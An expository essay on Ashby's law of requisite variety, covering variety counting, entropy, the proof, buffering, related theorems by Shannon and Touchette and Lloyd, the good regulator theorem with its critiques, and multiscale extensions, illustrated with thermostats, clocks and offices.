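# The law of requisite variety and the capacity needed to regulate a complex world

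## What regulation is and how variety is counted

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated the law of requisite variety, a theorem about regulation, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Under this law, a regulator can hold an outcome steady only if it has enough different responses to meet the disturbances that reach it. A thermostat and a pilot in rough air are both regulators in this sense. The theorem doesn't depend on what the regulator is made of, so it applies equally to a government or to an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. It therefore bears on whether anyone could run a whole economy or society from one place.

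Ashby (1903–1972) took a degree in zoology at Cambridge, trained in medicine in London and spent the next three decades in psychiatric posts, according to the Science Museum Group's *Ashby, William Ross 1903*. Cybernetics began as his hobby. In 1928, while still a student, he started a private journal to relax, and by his death it filled more than 7,000 pages. The British Library's *Pioneering cybernetics* (2016) dates his idea of a machine that would reproduce the brain's adaptive behaviour to 1936 at the latest. He got one working in March 1948, the Homeostat, which newspapers called "the Robot Brain". The journal also records the law's origins, according to the archives of the University of Illinois, where he taught from 1960 to 1970. The statistician Cosma Shalizi's *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* lists Norbert Wiener, Herbert Simon and Stafford Beer among the better-known people he influenced,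 and describes the law as a very simple theorem with profound consequences.

Wiener, an American mathematician, had defined cybernetics as the science of control and communication in animals and machines. Ashby called it "the art of steermanship". Its practitioners studied how systems behave and mostly ignored what they are made of. If a variable oscillated, it hardly mattered to them whether it was the position of a point on a wheel or a voltage in a circuit. Ashby hoped this approach would provide a shared vocabulary, so that knowledge of servo-mechanisms could help people who studied the cerebellum. He also hoped it would provide a way to study systems so interconnected that an investigator cannot vary one factor at a time, such as the cerebral cortex, the ant-hill and the human economic system.

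The approach is also unusual in starting from everything that could happen and asking why so little of it does. Ashby illustrated this with a fertilised egg. An older kind of biologist asks why the egg grows at all and looks for its sources of energy. A cyberneticist takes the energy for granted and asks why the egg grows into a rabbit rather than a dog or a fish. Regulation is one reason so few of the possible outcomes occur.

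### Regulators, disturbances and essential variables

Suppose a cat attacks a mouse. Ashby lists states the mouse might be in afterwards, including various postures and temperatures, having two ears or one, being in four separate pieces, and being a solution of amino acids in the cat's bloodstream. The mouse survives if the attack leaves it in one of the states that count as "living mouse", even if it has lost an ear. In practice, a biologist would define the living states by a few quantities that have to stay within limits, which Ashby calls the essential variables. A disturbance is any event that would push these variables outside their limits if nothing counteracted it. The regulator is whatever acts between the disturbance and the essential variables to prevent this.

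His simplest case is a laboratory water-bath with a thermostat. The essential variable is the water temperature, which should stay between 36 and 37 degrees Celsius. The disturbances include cold draughts, a splash of cold water or a cold flask lowered into the bath. The regulator is the heating machinery. An automatic pilot has three essential variables (yaw, pitch and roll), and its disturbances include gusts of wind, passengers walking about the cabin and engines that pull unevenly.

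Somebody has to choose the limits. Ashby concedes that even the boundary around "living mouse" rests on what is practical and convenient. People will argue over the choice for a society, though not for a water-bath, and two people who disagree about which variables are essential may also disagree about whether a regulator is succeeding.

A good regulator blocks the flow of information from the disturbances to the essential variables. To illustrate this, Ashby imagines that a seller offers him two water-baths, and he tests each for a day against similar disturbances. Model A's temperature record wanders up and down, while Model B's is nearly flat. He judges B the better bath because he can't tell from its record when heat or cold had struck, as he can from A's. In the same way, someone in a well air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn can't tell what the weather is doing, and passengers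 on a plane with a good automatic pilot can't tell whether the air outside is gusty.

Regulation takes more than blocking information. Ashby asks for a range that is both narrow and in the right place. A bath that stayed at 20 degrees whatever happened would block information perfectly but be useless for the job. The blocking also need not be perfect, since a bath that drifts between 36.2 and 36.8 degrees with the weather lets a little information through and does no harm.

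### The shell and the fencer

A tortoise and a fencer both keep their essential variables within limits under attack, but by very different means. The tortoise's shell absorbs many kinds of blows and bites, so little of their force reaches the soft tissue underneath. It works the same way whether a dog bites it or a stone falls on it, and the tortoise need not know which happened. Ashby puts tree bark, the seal's blubber and the human skull in the same class. This passive absorption of disturbances, which requires no selection of a response, is usually called buffering. A stockpile works in much the same way, since it covers a shortfall whatever the cause.

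A fencer without armour has to see each thrust coming, prepare for it and meet it with a suitable parry, so his defence must be as complex and mobile as the attack. He needs as much information as he can get, yet if he is skilful, he ends the duel with the same blood volume he would have had without it. In Ashby's account, information flows freely into the parts of the fencer that can safely vary (his eyes, his nerves, the position of his arm) but never reaches the parts that must stay constant.

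Ashby argues that variety comes to an organism in two forms. Some of it acts directly on the essential variables, and the organism must block that part. The rest enters as information, which the organism can use to choose a response that blocks the first part. For him, this explains why higher animals have sensitive skins, and an instinct for play and curiosity that brings them more variety than they immediately need, even though disturbances are dangerous and hiding might seem safer.

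Most real regulation combines the two defences. In stating the law, Ashby separates the regulator, which selects a response, from the "hard external world", which determines the outcome of each combination of disturbance and response. That world may absorb some of the variety without any action by the regulator. Occasionally this is enough for survival, but more often the regulator has to respond actively to the variety that remains.

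### Counting variety

Comparing a regulator with its disturbances requires a unit. Ashby uses the word "variety" for the number of distinguishable elements in a set. The sequence c, b, c, a, c, c, a, b, c, b, b, a has twelve letters but only three different ones, so its variety is three.

A set's variety depends on which elements an observer can distinguish. For example, a semaphore signaller has two arms, each of which can take eight positions, giving 64 combinations. But an observer too far away to tell which arm is which cannot distinguish "A up, B down" from "A down, B up", and so can see only 36 different signals. Ashby warns that a set's variety may be ill defined until one specifies the observer and their powers of discrimination.

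Counts soon become unwieldy because the possibilities of independent things multiply. One on-off switch has two states, ten independent switches have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and twenty have more than a million. Ashby therefore also uses "variety" to mean the base-2 logarithm of the count, measured in bits. Bits add instead of multiplying, so one switch has 1 bit, ten have 10 and twenty have 20. A pack of 52 cards has 5.7 bits, and a thing that can only be in one state has none.

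Bits are convenient, but they make large gaps look small because each extra bit doubles the number of states. A regulator with 10 bits of responses facing 20 bits of disturbances has only about one response for every thousand disturbances.

### Constraint

A British traffic light has three lamps. If each could be on or off independently, there would be eight combinations, or 3 bits. Drivers see only four, or 2 bits: red, red with yellow, green, and yellow. Ashby calls this shortfall a constraint, his term for any case in which less variety occurs than might have occurred.

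The same light is far more constrained when watched over time. Suppose a clock drives it through its four signals in a fixed order. Twenty successive signals, each freely chosen from the four, could make 4<sup>20</sup> different sequences, which is 40 bits. With the clock, only four are possible, one for each starting point, so the variety of the sequence is still 2 bits. Ashby concludes that "how much variety does this light have?" is a bad question until somebody has said which set they are counting. He thought many apparent contradictions come from two people counting different sets associated with the same object.

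Constraints are everywhere. Four loose chair legs have 24 degrees of freedom (six each), but the assembled chair has only six. Every law of nature is a constraint, because it rules out some conceivable events. An anti-aircraft gunner can aim ahead of a plane only because the plane cannot jump across the sky, and because each design and each pilot has characteristic flight patterns. Events are predictable just to the extent that they are constrained, and Ashby suggests that an organism can likewise adapt just to the extent that its world is constrained. Multiplying together the number of values that each part of a large system could conceivably take will therefore greatly overestimate the system's variety, possibly by hundreds of orders of magnitude.

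### Entropy and mutual information

A plain count treats a state that turns up every minute and one that turns up once a century as equals. Entropy, a measure that the American mathematician Claude Shannon devised for the theory of communication, corrects for this by weighting each state by its probability. If the states have probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

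Entropy is, roughly, an observer's average uncertainty before looking. Ashby calculates it for a traffic light whose red and green signals last 25 seconds each and whose two other signals last 5 seconds each. A motorist who arrives at a random moment finds red 42% of the time, green 42%, and each of the others 8%. The entropy is 1.65 bits (Ashby gets 1.63 because he rounds the probabilities first). If all four signals were equally likely, it would be 2 bits, the maximum for four states. It is lower here because the light is usually red or green, so the observer is slightly less uncertain.

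Using entropy requires more assumptions than counting possibilities does. The probabilities must cover every possibility and add up to one, and for a process that unfolds over time, Shannon's theorems assume that it has run long enough to settle down. Telephone engineers could usually rely on these conditions, but Ashby thought biologists often could not, and he compared the subject to "a jungle full of pitfalls". The conditions seem even harder to meet in an economy, where some of the disturbances that matter most have never happened before.

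Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It equals the entropy of the second thing minus the entropy that remains once the first is known. It quantifies the difference between the two water-baths. Suppose that each hour somebody either opens a window onto cold air or leaves it shut, with equal probability. The uncertainty about the window is then 1 bit. If bath A cools whenever the window is open and only then, its thermometer reading removes all of that uncertainty, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the reading indicates the wrong window position one time in ten, whether the window is open or shut, the mutual information falls to about 0.53 bits. Bath B's reading is the same either way, so its mutual information with the window is zero.

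The fencer's regulation involves two measures of mutual information. The mutual information between his opponent's thrusts and his own blood volume is close to zero because the mutual information between the thrusts and his parries is high. If he parried at random, he would be wounded and lose blood. The tortoise keeps the first measure low without needing the second to be high. This is the difference between buffering, which protects the tortoise, and active regulation, which protects the fencer. The law of requisite variety limits what active regulation can achieve.

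### Comparing a regulator with its world

In easy cases the comparison is trivial, and Ashby admitted that the law then hardly deserves stating. A press photographer whose twenty subjects all differ in distance and brightness needs a camera with at least twenty settings. The exercises he set his readers are more revealing. In one of them an insect has an optic nerve of a hundred fibres, each of which carries 20 bits per second, and it faces ten dangers, any of which may or may not be present in a given second. The nerve carries 2,000 bits per second and the dangers amount to 10, so the eyes are ample. (Whether the insect has a suitable movement for each of the 1,024 combinations is a separate matter, and a nerve cannot settle it.)

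Another exercise works backwards from the capacity of the controls to the size of the disturbances. A ship's bridge can order one of nine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second, which comes to about 6.3 bits per second. Experience shows that this is normally enough, so the gusts, traffic and shoals that threaten the ship normally require no more than about 6.3 bits per second of response, not counting whatever the hull withstands without any action from the bridge.

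Ashby could write these numbers into his exercises, but for a hospital or a world economy someone has to find them, and decide which disturbances count, how strongly constraint links them and how much buffering will reduce the load. The remaining question is how to judge whether a given regulator can cope with a given world.

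## Stating the law and checking its proof

Ashby presents the law as a game played on a table of letters by two players, D (the disturbances) and R (the regulator). D picks a row, then R sees the row and picks a column. The letter where the row and column cross is the outcome, and R wins if it is R's target letter. The entries stand for the external world, which R can't alter.

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
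| **1** | b | a | c |
| **2** | a | c | b |
| **3** | c | b | a |

R can always win this game. If the target is a, R answers 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R can force b or c in the same way. But if R always plays the same column, D effectively chooses which of the three letters comes up.

Some tables make R's task easier. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler expects a guest but doesn't know which of three people it will be. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. The butler can serve whichever guest arrives, because sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs B, so two drinks are enough for three possible guests.

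To get a general theorem, Ashby sets such cases aside at first. He assumes that, for any one response, different disturbances give different outcomes, so no letter appears twice in a column. If D changes rows, R must change columns to keep the same outcome.

### The proof by counting

A strategy for R is a rule that assigns one response to each disturbance. Take any strategy and any one outcome, and ask how many disturbances could end in that outcome. Each response can turn at most one disturbance into it, because no column repeats a letter. If R has three responses, then at most three disturbances can end there. In general,

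$$\text{number of outcomes} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{number of disturbances}}{\text{number of responses}}$$

That is the whole proof. (Ashby's own version goes down the table row by row and reaches the same bound.)

A clock with a single hand illustrates the bound. A disturbance leaves the hand at one of the twelve hours, d, counting 12 o'clock as 0. The regulator can leave it there or move it forward one or two hours, so r is 0, 1 or 2 and the outcome is (d + r) mod 12. The bound is 12/3, or four outcomes. The regulator can achieve this by moving the hand forward to the next of 0, 3, 6 and 9, or leaving it alone if it is already at one of them. From 1 o'clock it moves the hand two hours, from 2 o'clock one hour, and from 3 o'clock none. It can't get down to three outcomes, because the hand can reach each hour from only three starting points, so three outcomes would cover only nine of the twelve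 disturbances.

In bits, the division becomes a subtraction. The disturbances have 3.58 bits of variety and the responses 1.58, which leaves 2 bits, or four outcomes. Writing V<sub>D</sub>, V<sub>R</sub> and V<sub>O</sub> for the variety of the disturbances, responses and outcomes in bits, the law is

$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R$$

Ashby summarized this as "variety can destroy variety". If only one outcome is acceptable, V<sub>O</sub> must be zero, and the regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

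Ashby points out that the proof doesn't depend on experiment, because it concerns only how letters can be arranged in a table. A new electronic circuit can't overturn it, any more than it could let someone arrange three objects as the corners of a square. Greater intelligence doesn't help either, since the proof covers every possible strategy, including the best one. But someone can still be wrong about the table, because whether a real hospital or economy satisfies the condition about repeats is a question of fact that can't be settled by the theorem.

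### Why enough variety may not be enough

The law gives a lower bound on the variety of outcomes, but a regulator with enough variety to meet that bound can still fail. Suppose the clock's hand has to end up between 12 and 3 o'clock. There are four acceptable hours, and the regulator can reduce the outcomes to four, so it has just enough variety. But if the hand starts anywhere from 4 to 9 o'clock, a move of two hours or less won't bring it into the acceptable range, so the regulator fails for half of the disturbances.

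If the regulator can instead move the hand on by 0, 4 or 8 hours, it succeeds every time. It leaves the hand alone if the hand starts between 12 and 3, moves it on eight hours from a start between 4 and 7, and moves it on four hours from a start between 8 and 11. The previous regulator also had 1.58 bits of responses, but they were the wrong responses for this task.

Sometimes no strategy reaches the bound. Ashby's main example is a table with nine disturbances and three responses, so the bound is three outcomes, but the fewest R can achieve is five. One disturbance leads to outcome b whatever R does, and another leads only to outcomes that appear in no other row, so these two rows need two different outcomes. No outcome appears in more than three of the remaining seven rows, so those rows need at least three more.

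The law is therefore useful mainly for ruling regulators out. A government with too few responses will fail, but one with plenty may still have the wrong ones or choose badly among them.

### The law in terms of information

The count gives the regulator credit for every response it could make. The entropy version of the law is stricter. Let D, R and E be the disturbance, the response and the resulting value of the essential variables, and let H(E|R) be the uncertainty that remains about E after learning R. Then

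$$H(E) \ge H(E|R) \ge H(D|R) = H(D) + H(R|D) - H(R)$$

The first step holds because learning the response can't, on average, make anyone more uncertain about the outcome. The second uses the condition about repeats. For a given response, each disturbance leads to a different outcome, so someone who saw the outcome could work back to the disturbance. The outcome must then be at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The last step is bookkeeping. The total uncertainty about D and R is the same whichever one an observer learns first, so H(R) + H(D|R) equals H(D) + H(R|D). (The online edition of Ashby's book prints the conditional entropy of E in the last line of his proof, where the argument requires that of R.)

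Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso (2015), in *Towards Quantum Cybernetics*, point out that H(R) − H(R|D) is the mutual information between the response and the disturbance. Writing it as I(R;D), the law becomes

$$H(E) \ge H(D) - I(R;D)$$

So regulation depends on how closely the regulator's actions track the disturbances. Suppose all twelve positions of the clock's hand are equally likely, and the regulator can move it by any number of hours but chooses at random. Its responses have 3.58 bits of variety, the same as the disturbances. But its choices carry no information about where the hand started, so the hand can still end up anywhere on the dial.

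A regulator with only partial information can regulate only partially. If it can again move the hand 0, 1 or 2 hours, but sees only whether the hand is at an odd or an even hour, it has 1 bit of information. At least 2.58 bits of uncertainty must then remain, equivalent to six equally likely outcomes. The regulator can reach this minimum by moving the hand on one hour from even positions and leaving it at odd ones. The third response, a move of 2 hours, can't reduce the uncertainty further.

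Ashby concludes that a regulator's capacity to regulate can't exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. He gives the example of a general facing ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers each bring him reports at 60 letters a minute, with 2 bits per letter, for eight hours a day. Together they deliver 576,000 bits, under 6% of what the enemy can generate. The general can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day, so even with perfect intelligence he could match less than 4% of the enemy's variety.

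The exercise assumes that every manoeuvre calls for a different reply, and that all replies come from the general. Real armies depend heavily on officers who respond without waiting for orders. A similar qualification applies to Ashby's remark about Hitler, whose control over Germany was commonly described as total. Ashby wrote that, by the law, it amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", though he left this to be tested in the future. The figure seems right for Hitler's own decisions. If the regulator includes the officials who acted for him, its capacity was far greater, but they did most of the choosing.

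For one-off or correlated events, where the conditions for using Shannon's entropy fail, Girolami and colleagues go back to Ashby's original count.

### Buffering

The butler's problem was easy because two guests would accept the same drink. Ashby brings such cases back into the law by allowing each outcome to appear up to k times in a column. Each response can then turn k disturbances into the same outcome, so the minimum number of outcomes falls by a factor of k. In bits, with K = log<sub>2</sub> k,

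$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R - K$$

The buffering term K measures how much variety the world absorbs without any choice by the regulator. Suppose the clock's mechanism lets the hand rest only at even hours, so that a hand left at 5 slips back to 4. Twelve disturbances now lead to six outcomes even if the regulator does nothing, which is 1 bit of buffering. With three responses, the bound falls from four outcomes to two. A regulator with moves of 0, 2 or 4 hours reaches this bound by bringing the hand to either 12 or 6. One with moves of 0, 1 or 2 hours can reduce the outcomes only to three. The entropy version has the same correction, H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(R;D) − K.

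In *The Law of Requisite Variety* on the Principia Cybernetica Web, Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn reject the popular version of the law, that a regulator must have at least as much variety as the disturbances. They object that it leaves out K, and they mention a bacterium that survives with only two kinds of action. The popular version also assumes that only one outcome is acceptable. Most essential variables have a range of acceptable values, which reduces the requirement further. For a society with large stockpiles and wide tolerances, the popular version could greatly overstate what a regulator needs.

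### Shannon's tenth theorem

Ashby found the law while studying biology and later noticed that Shannon had proved something similar about telephone and telegraph lines. He explained the connection in *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958). Shannon's tenth theorem concerns a noisy line with a second channel that carries corrections. The correction channel can remove no more noise than the amount of information it can carry.

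In Ashby's translation, the noise is the disturbance and the correction channel is the regulator. Unlike most messages, the one transmitted here is a constant value, such as a temperature or blood volume, so its entropy is zero.

In one of Ashby's examples of noise, a line carries 0s and 1s in equal numbers and gets one symbol in a hundred wrong. The noise destroys 0.081 bits per symbol, so someone who could see both ends of the line would need to send only about 81 bits of corrections for every thousand symbols. Because errors are rare, reporting "right" or "wrong" after each symbol would waste most of the channel's capacity. But encoding the corrections efficiently causes a delay, since the sender has to collect a long run of symbols first. That delay is usually acceptable in a telegraph office but not in fencing, where a fencer must parry each thrust as it comes.

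### What a bit of information can buy

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, working at MIT, derived a related limit from physics. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare two kinds of controller. An open-loop controller acts without observing the system, like a heater on a timer. A closed-loop controller measures the system first and acts on what it finds. If X is the state of the system and C the state of the controller, the entropy that a closed-loop controller can remove satisfies

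$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C)$$

where ΔH<sub>open</sub> is the most that any open-loop controller could remove. Each bit of information gathered about the system therefore buys at most one extra bit of order. The proof treats the system, the controller and their surroundings as one closed system whose total entropy stays constant, so a reduction in one place has to show up elsewhere as an increase or as a change in correlations.

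Their simplest example amounts to a coin under a cup. The controller can leave the coin as it is or turn it over. If it doesn't look, the coin is equally likely to end up heads or tails whichever action it takes. If it looks, it gains 1 bit of information and can make sure the coin ends up heads, which removes 1 bit of uncertainty. A machine that could set the coin to heads from either side would not need to look. The open-loop term accounts for such actions, much as K accounts for the tortoise's shell.

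Touchette and Lloyd then apply the inequality to chaotic systems, in which small errors keep growing. If errors double at every step, the system produces 1 bit of new uncertainty per step. A controller that can nudge the system but can't make it less chaotic needs at least 1 bit of information per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. It has to get these bits by measuring the system, and more computing power can't replace those measurements.

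The phrase "one bit for one bit" needs some care, however, because one bit of information can improve control by more than one bit. For example, a system may be equally likely to be in any of four states. Action A sends states 1 and 2 to a fifth state, "rest", and leaves 3 and 4 where they are. Action B sends 3 and 4 to rest and leaves 1 and 2 where they are. Without information about the state, a controller can remove only half a bit of uncertainty with either action. If it first learns which pair the system is in, it can always bring the system to rest, which removes both bits. The 1 bit of information therefore improves the result by 1.5 bits.

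This doesn't break the theorem, because Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, defines the open-loop term as the largest entropy reduction that blind action could achieve from any starting distribution. That includes a distribution in which the system is certain to be in state 1 or 2. Compared with blind action from the actual starting distribution, using a well-chosen observation can increase the entropy reduction by more than the number of bits observed.

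### The good regulator theorem

Perhaps a regulator that has to track a system must also contain a model of that system. Roger Conant, an engineer at the University of Illinois, and Ashby claimed to have proved this in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They hoped to show designers that a model was necessary. They also hoped to give brain science a theoretical basis, because if the result held, a brain that regulates well would have to model its surroundings.

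They concentrate on regulators that respond to the causes of disturbances. A regulator that responds only to errors can never be perfect, because some error has to occur before it acts. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain makes the body generate more heat when the blood cools. But if ice-cold air blows past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have detected the cold. The centre in the brain serves only as a reserve.

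In the theorem, S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's response and Z is the outcome they jointly produce. The probabilities of the states are fixed, and a regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each response in each state. Conant and Ashby define the best regulator as one that minimizes the entropy H(Z).

The proof starts by supposing that, in some state, a regulator with the lowest possible outcome entropy sometimes makes a response that leads to outcome z<sub>1</sub> and sometimes one that leads to z<sub>2</sub>. Shifting a little probability from one response to the other, in whichever direction makes the probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal, would lower the entropy. This contradicts the assumption that the entropy was already as low as possible, so all the responses the regulator uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome. One can therefore keep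 one response per state and drop the rest without doing any worse. This leaves a mapping from states to responses, which Conant and Ashby call a model.

For the clock, the "model" is a list of twelve positions with a move of 0, 1 or 2 hours beside each. The list doesn't describe how the clock works or predict where the hand will go next. If doing nothing is always best, a list with "do nothing" beside every state also counts as a model. Conant and Ashby admitted that one could make almost any such claim true by adjusting the definitions, but they thought their version was substantial enough to be worth stating.

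Many readers have disagreed. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), suggests that the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper may be the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. He says the claim is false if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables and structure. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the paper's definition of a model covers systems that use no internal model, so the theorem isn't evidence that good regulators need one. Even under that definition, the theorem doesn't prove that every good regulator must be a model. Some regulators that choose at random between equally good responses do just as well, and Conant and Ashby can say only that these are unnecessarily complex.

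Conant and Ashby's criterion of success is also odd, because it favours consistent outcomes even when they are bad. A commenter on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* imagines a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that tries to remove the garbage succeeds on some days and fails on others, so the outcome varies. One that does nothing gets filthy streets every day, and by this criterion it is the better regulator. Another commenter replied that Conant and Ashby had claimed only to minimise entropy. That is a fair defence of the proof, but it makes the theorem a poor guide for anyone who cares which outcome they get. Touchette and Lloyd more carefully describe the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite for control.

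Wentworth's repair replaces low entropy with expected utility and adds a delay. The regulator first receives some data and stores what it needs. Later it is given one of many possible tasks and has to act on what it stored. With a single known task, it could store just the answer. But suppose the tasks are so varied that any difference in what the data imply about the system would change the best action in at least one of them. Then the regulator has to store everything the data reveal about the system. If it stores nothing else, the stored information is a model in a much fuller sense. The commenters apply this to neural networks, which learn from training data and later must handle new inputs. The result depends on the variety of the tasks, so a regulator with one narrow job may still need to store very little.

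Boyd, Mandal and Crutchfield (2016), in *Leveraging Environmental Correlations*, found something similar in thermodynamics. They studied idealised machines that read a string of symbols and use its statistical regularities to turn heat into work. A machine with no memory does as well as any other finite machine when successive symbols are independent, but if the string has patterns that extend over time, the best machine needs memory that matches the memory of the process producing the string. This result about extracting work doesn't carry over directly to keeping an economy within limits, but it suggests that the structure a regulator needs depends on the structure it has to exploit.

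The most general repair changes what it means to have a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, count an agent as a good regulator if there is some set of acceptable joint states of agent and environment that the pair never leaves once inside. For each internal state of the agent, an observer can list the environment states that go with it in this set and treat the list as the agent's "belief" about which state the environment might be in. Because the pair never leaves the set, these beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and receives new information. Every good regulator therefore has a model in this sense, although the observer attributes it to the agent.

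The proof works even for a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its unchanging "belief" is that the environment is in one of the acceptable states and will stay there. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial. They contrast it with a detective who rules out suspects as the clues come in, and whose attributed beliefs would match what the detective has worked out. Most regulators probably fall between the two. Conant and Ashby had advised designers to begin by building a model, and Virgo and colleagues therefore decline to repeat that advice. The theorem also doesn't require someone who wants to regulate a society to hold a detailed replica of it, since how much they need to represent depends on which differences call for a different response.

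## Deciding which variety has to be matched

A controller can be much simpler than the system it controls. A household thermostat has 1 bit of responses (heater on or heater off), and it keeps a room comfortable. The air in a 50-cubic-metre room contains more than 10²⁷ molecules, and fully describing their positions and motions would take at least that many bits. The thermostat is thus a counterexample to the slogan that people often shorten the law to, that a controller must be as complex as what it controls. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (Gershenson, 2014) proposes an almost identical "law of requisite complexity", which requires a controller to be "at least as complex as the system it attempts to control".

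A thermostat can ignore the molecules in a room's air because almost all of their arrangements call for the same response. Ryan (2008), in *What is a Systems Approach?*, counts several disturbances as one if a single response can counter them all. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, likewise define a system's environment as the set of states that require different behaviour from it. Gershenson excludes only things that don't affect the system, which still counts too much. A draught that cools the room by a tenth of a degree affects the system, but the thermostat doesn't need a separate response to it.

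The same applies to Gershenson's example of a factory robot. He says a robot that installs four types of screw must distinguish four situations, and one that also handles two new types must distinguish six. That's right if every type needs different handling. If the two new types need the same handling as each other, five responses are enough.

### What sets the load

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an office that has to stay within 2 degrees of 20°C. Suppose that without heating or cooling the office would settle at some whole number of degrees from 8 to 32, depending on the weather and the number of people inside, which makes 25 possible disturbances. The regulator knows which one it faces, and each of its responses raises or lowers the temperature by a fixed number of degrees.

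If the office had to be at exactly 20 degrees, each disturbance would need its own response, so the regulator would need 25 responses. With a tolerance of 2 degrees, it needs only five: +10, +5, 0, −5 and −10. The first brings anything from 8 to 12 degrees into the acceptable range, the second does the same for 13 to 17, and so on. In general, the regulator needs at least as many responses as the number of disturbances divided by the number of acceptable outcomes, which is Ashby's inequality rearranged.

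| Acceptable range (°C) | Acceptable temperatures | Responses needed | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 only | 1 | 25 | 4.6 |
| 19 to 21 | 3 | 9 | 3.2 |
| 18 to 22 | 5 | 5 | 2.3 |
| 16 to 24 | 9 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 8 to 32 | 25 | 1 | 0 |

Allowing an error of one degree either way removes 16 of the 25 responses, but widening the allowance from 2 degrees to 4 removes only two more. Perfect regulation therefore requires far more capacity than regulation that allows a small error.

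Each additional essential variable increases the variety that the regulator must match. If the office must also control its humidity, and this too takes five responses, there are 25 combinations of temperature and humidity to deal with. Ten independent variables with five responses each would give almost ten million combinations. The regulator's responses multiply in the same way, so ten separate dials with five settings each would cover them all, but somebody would still have to build and operate the dials. A controller that held only a few variables steady and let the rest drift would have a much easier job, so it could be powerful without governing well.

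Constraints on the environment reduce the variety a regulator has to match. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam describe two rooms, each with a thermostat. If the rooms need heat independently of each other, there are four possible situations, and the thermostats must be able to act independently. If both rooms always get cold together, there are only two situations, and a single switch for both heaters is enough. But a regulator that relies on a constraint can fail when the constraint stops holding, as the single switch does if somebody opens a window in one of the rooms. Chin and colleagues warn that norms, beliefs and knowledge drift, so a social system with enough variety today may not have enough tomorrow.

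The load also depends on how quickly a response must come. Suppose the office starts at 20 degrees and cools by 1 degree an hour when the heating is off. The regulator has two hours to act if the tolerance is 2 degrees, and four hours if it is 4 degrees. A thermostat that checks every three hours would fail in the first case and succeed in the second, so wider limits give the regulator more time as well as reducing the number of responses. Timing also matters when disturbances arrive together. Chin and colleagues give the example of a company that can easily deal with one Freedom of Information request but may miss the legal deadline if a thousand arrive at once.

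### The bacterium

Heylighen and Joslyn, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, mention a bacterium that has to find food and avoid poisons in a world with many kinds of danger and opportunity. It has two actions, which are to increase or reduce the rate of its random movements.

They explain that blind movement is normally enough to bring the bacterium to a favourable place. It doesn't need a different response to each poison, because moving somewhere else deals with all of them. It also doesn't need to know where the food is if it can keep trying. If each random movement has a one-in-four chance of taking it somewhere suitable, where it then stays, the chance that it is still searching is about 6% after ten movements and about 0.3% after twenty. The bacterium lacks the variety to pick the right direction, but repetition makes up for this. Heylighen and Joslyn count such spontaneous loss of variety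 as buffering, so the theorem already allows for it.

Trial and error works only for a regulator that can survive its errors. If a poison killed every bacterium whose first movement didn't take it to safety, three in four would die. A government could use trial and error to find a workable parking policy, but not to handle a nuclear accident safely.

The Principia Cybernetica Web also advises designers to maximise a system's internal variety, on the grounds that the disturbances it might meet are unlimited. But the bacterium copes with only two actions. The theorem doesn't justify adding responses beyond those that the essential variables require, though a designer who is unsure which disturbances the system will meet may reasonably want some in reserve.

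### Matching at every scale

So far, the count has treated a response that takes one person the same as one that takes a thousand. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (Allen, Stacey and Bar-Yam, 2014) describes this as a key limitation of the law. Describing a falling raindrop might take as much information as describing a falling rock, but a person needs to respond only to the rock. Similarly, air molecules hit us all the time, but we have to respond only when they move together, as in a strong wind.

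Allen and colleagues say that Ashby's examples require a unique reaction to each action of the environment, which is a little unfair, since Ashby's butler could serve two guests the same drink. But they are right that his count leaves out the size of a response. They called for a version of the law in which large-scale changes require large-scale responses, where the scale of a behaviour is the number of components involved. The body seems to be organised like this. Skin keeps out most infections without any specific response, clotting and inflammation respond generically to injuries, and the adaptive immune system identifies particular pathogens at the molecular level.

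Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam later proved a law of this kind. They pair each component of the regulator with the part of the environment it has to respond to. The regulator "matches" the environment if the state of each component is enough to tell an observer the state of its partner. To measure the information at each scale, they cut the regulator into more and more groups of components, splitting one group in two each time. Let S(n) be the sum of the entropies of the groups when there are n of them, with S(0) = 0. The complexity at scale n is then

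$$C(n) = S(n) - S(n-1)$$

C(1) is the entropy of the whole regulator. At larger scales, C(n) is the mutual information between the two groups that the latest cut separated. Any information they share now appears in both groups, so the sum counts it once more than before. So C(n) is roughly the information that at least n components share.

Under the multiscale law, a regulator that matches its environment must have a C(n) at least as large as the environment's at every scale, as long as both are divided into parts in the same way. The proof relies on each of the regulator's components determining the environmental part it is paired with, which means that two groups of environmental parts can't share more information than the corresponding groups of components do.

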